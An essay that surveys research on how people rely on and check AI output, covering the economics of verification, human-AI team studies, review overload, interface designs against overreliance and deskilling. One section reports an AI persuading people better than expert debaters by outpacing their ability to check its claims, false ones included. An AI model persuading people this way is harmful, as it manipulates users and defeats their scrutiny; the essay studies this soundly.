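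The officer would get 90 cases right if she always knew whether to believe herself or the AI, but that is too much to ask. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best result they could get by combining the information in their own first answers and the AI's. If the officer has only those two answers to go on, she should side with the AI whenever they disagree, because it is right in 20 of those 30 cases. She can then expect to get at most 80 right. To do better, she needs some sign of which answers are wrong, and she usually has to check to get one.

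### When checking stops paying

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs the officer 100, and that a check costs 4 and always finds the error. If the AI is wrong with probability q, checking pays only if

q × 100 > 4

| AI's error rate | Expected loss without checking | Cost of checking | Sensible choice | Errors that get through per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4 | Check | 0 |
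| 3% | 3 | 4 | Don't check | 30 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the officer stops checking its answers, and undetected errors rise from none to 30 per thousand answers. She isn't overrelying on the AI, because checking would be a greater burden to her than the errors it would catch. She is slightly better off, since her average burden per answer falls from 4 to 3. But applicants whom the bank wrongly turns down are harmed by the errors and save no effort.

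*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) proves a more general version of this rule, in which people can also ignore the AI. Let ρ be the chance that the answer is right, V the value of a right answer, D the damage from a wrong one and c the cost of a check. If c is small enough, a person should check only when ρ is between c/V and 1 − c/D. She should ignore the AI when ρ is below that range and trust it without checking when ρ is above it. In the officer's case, if V is 20, she should check an AI that is right between 20% and 96% of the time.

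People can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who catches the same share of the remaining errors with each extra minute of checking. She should stop when the errors she would catch in another minute are no longer worth the time. That happens at the same remaining error rate whether the AI's initial error rate was 10% or 2%. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time, but just as many errors remain when she stops. In one variant of the model, slightly more remain.

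A worker who thinks the AI makes half as many errors as it does will stop checking too soon and miss twice as many errors as she would if she knew the true rate. This is overreliance, because more checking would have been worth the time. She also finishes earlier, so a company that judges an AI by the time it saves would count her mistake as a benefit.

In these models, errors are assumed to be no harder to find when they are rare. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output may take more effort to verify. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. Many people use a simpler rule. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some users said they check when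 a result looks "suspicious", but this misses errors that look normal, such as a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

### People with AI against AI alone

Experiments show much the same pattern as the loan example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The results varied widely, as in these two tasks from a single study:

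| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. Across the experiments, working together brought a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. This is a concern for any company that plans to have employees approve the decisions of an AI that outperforms them.

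Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported similar results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

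Taking the better of the two in each experiment is a slightly harsh standard, since some of the winners will have been lucky. It is also the wrong standard where law or ethics requires a person to decide, because the improvement over people alone matters more there. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing tasks this way would spare people from judging every answer, but these studies also differed in other ways, so the division may not have caused the better results.

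### When output outgrows review

In the experiments, people judged a fixed number of answers. At work, AI also increases the amount people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal, in June 2025, of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

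The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had limited attention.

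The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers did not fix AI-written code unusually often. Perhaps the code needed less review, and skipping some review was sensible. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the more cautious estimate is that AI raised their output about 1.5-fold, with changes across the company accounting for the rest of the increase. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

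A more accurate AI does not necessarily make up for the extra volume of material to check. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of prompting people to think first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click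 a button to reveal it.

The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Prompted to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

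Across all the questions, the designs made no difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since people did much better with the designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, at about 67% against 72% going by these averages. The designs seem to have made people more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They are therefore useful only where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

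Participants also found these designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose designs by user ratings could easily pick the ones that mislead people most. Prompting people to think first helped those who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Making people think hard about every case uses up attention even when their first answer was fine. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when the person is probably less accurate than the algorithm. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the chance that each would break the terms of pretrial release. In the groups that got advice, participants made their own estimate first. For one group, a program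 trained on earlier participants' estimates then determined whether to show the algorithm's estimate, which it did in 37% of cases.

| When participants saw the advice | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 |
| Always | 42.2 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 42.2 |
| When the program chose | 37.8 |

People followed the advice more often when they got less of it. They adopted the algorithm's exact figure in 74% of cases if the program chose when to show it, and in 31% if they always saw it. Other differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. But even among people who got advice at random, those who got less of it followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect".

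Constant advice also changed how people judged cases by themselves. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zero estimates themselves, even though participants were more accurate than usual when they gave them. People who received selective advice kept this strength.

Participants who used the selective system missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms, which the average error does not show. They rated 51% of these defendants as low risk, compared with 42% when advice was constant. But they also raised fewer false alarms, 23% compared with 38%. A court would have to decide which mistake is worse before adopting such a system. It would also have to consider that the participants were not judges, who might respond to the advice differently.

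*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that takes into account the effort of reconciling a disagreement. It gives advice only if its model of the person predicts at least a 50% chance that they will accept it. This would spare people many pointless arguments, but it could withhold a warning from someone who seldom listens and badly needs it.

### Answers that are cheap to check

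A designer can also make checking easier. If a check takes the loan officer 1 unit of effort instead of 4, it is worth doing at any error rate above 1%, so she should go back to checking the AI that is wrong 3% of the time.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it lowers that effort. Fok argues in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help only to the extent that they let someone verify the answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can check a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. By contrast, a list of the factors that counted most against a loan applicant doesn't show whether he would have repaid. Fok thinks most tasks are more like the loan than the maze,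 and that no style of explanation will change that.

This may be why the evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more with AI when it explained its answers, though this is only an association. Explanations can also backfire. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without evaluating the explanation itself.

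Pew's browsing data showed that readers of AI summaries seldom open the sources the assistant cites. To check a claim against a link, the reader has to open the page and find the right passage. Printing the relevant sentence beside the claim would make checking much easier, provided the quotation is accurate.

### Assistants that model the user

How much help someone needs depends on what she knows and what she is trying to do. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) propose "thought partners", AI systems that understand the user, that the user can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the task with her. They want developers to explicitly model the user's goals, beliefs (including false ones) and limited time, memory and attention. They doubt that these abilities will emerge reliably just from training larger models on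 more human data.

Their main tool is Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula are trying to learn, and the rest just want it to work. If 60% of the learners ask why the formula failed, but only 10% of the others do, a person who asks why is a learner with probability

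(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

The assistant could then explain the mistake and let her try to fix it. For someone who didn't ask why, the probability falls to 16%, and the corrected formula alone would probably suit him better.

Collins and colleagues propose a research programme, so there is less direct evidence for their approach than for the other designs. Noti and Chen's system is somewhat encouraging, because it improved people's estimates even though the only information it had about them in each case was their first guess. But building a model of the user requires solving the inversion problem, and a mistaken model could give beginners answers they can't check. An accurate model would also help anyone who wanted to talk people into something.

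### Arguments that arrive faster than people can check them

AI can already change people's minds without a detailed model of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours.

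The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent a further eight hours training against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds, so the quantity of information probably explains much of the AI's advantage.

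Herbert Simon's remark about people who talk faster than the rest of us can refute applies especially well here. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, but checking 37 claims at a minute each would take 37 minutes. Participants couldn't rely on instinct either, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also persuaded about as well as true ones. People could better judge the claims of an assistant that made fewer at a time, but they would also learn less from it.

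The effect mostly wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect can still matter if someone acts on it at once. In another experiment, people who had chatted with an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who had chatted with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. People may be more resistant when they aren't paid to stay in the conversation.

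### Whether help weakens people's own skill

A person who loses a skill also finds it harder to check the AI's work. If the effort of each check rises from 4 to 6 for the loan officer, she no longer gains by checking an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better than students who never had it when practising mathematics, but worse on a later test without AI. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had used AI did worse and were more likely to give up once they had to work without it. These participants were tested soon after the help ended, so the results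 may partly reflect frustration at losing it.

Programmers seem to face the same problem when learning something new. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 participants, in which those with AI understood an unfamiliar software library less well and were worse at finding faults in code than those without it. They did not save significant time either. The losses were greatest among people who used the AI passively.

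The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. The best-known study followed experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the objections. The study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of AI didn't help doctors detect more growths, which makes it less clear what help the doctors in this study could have come to depend on.

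Ordinary school records can't settle whether using AI weakens people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. Some experiments find no loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions one by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time and did not measurably weaken their skills afterwards.

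How people use the help may explain some of these differences. In an experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated AI for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. Their later performance depended more on how much they had still reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked.

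Designers can encourage such reasoning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to delegate less work to an assistant. It also notes that assistants that ask guiding questions instead of giving answers can prevent skill loss. But people who practise with such assistants have not yet become better at working alone than people who practise without AI.
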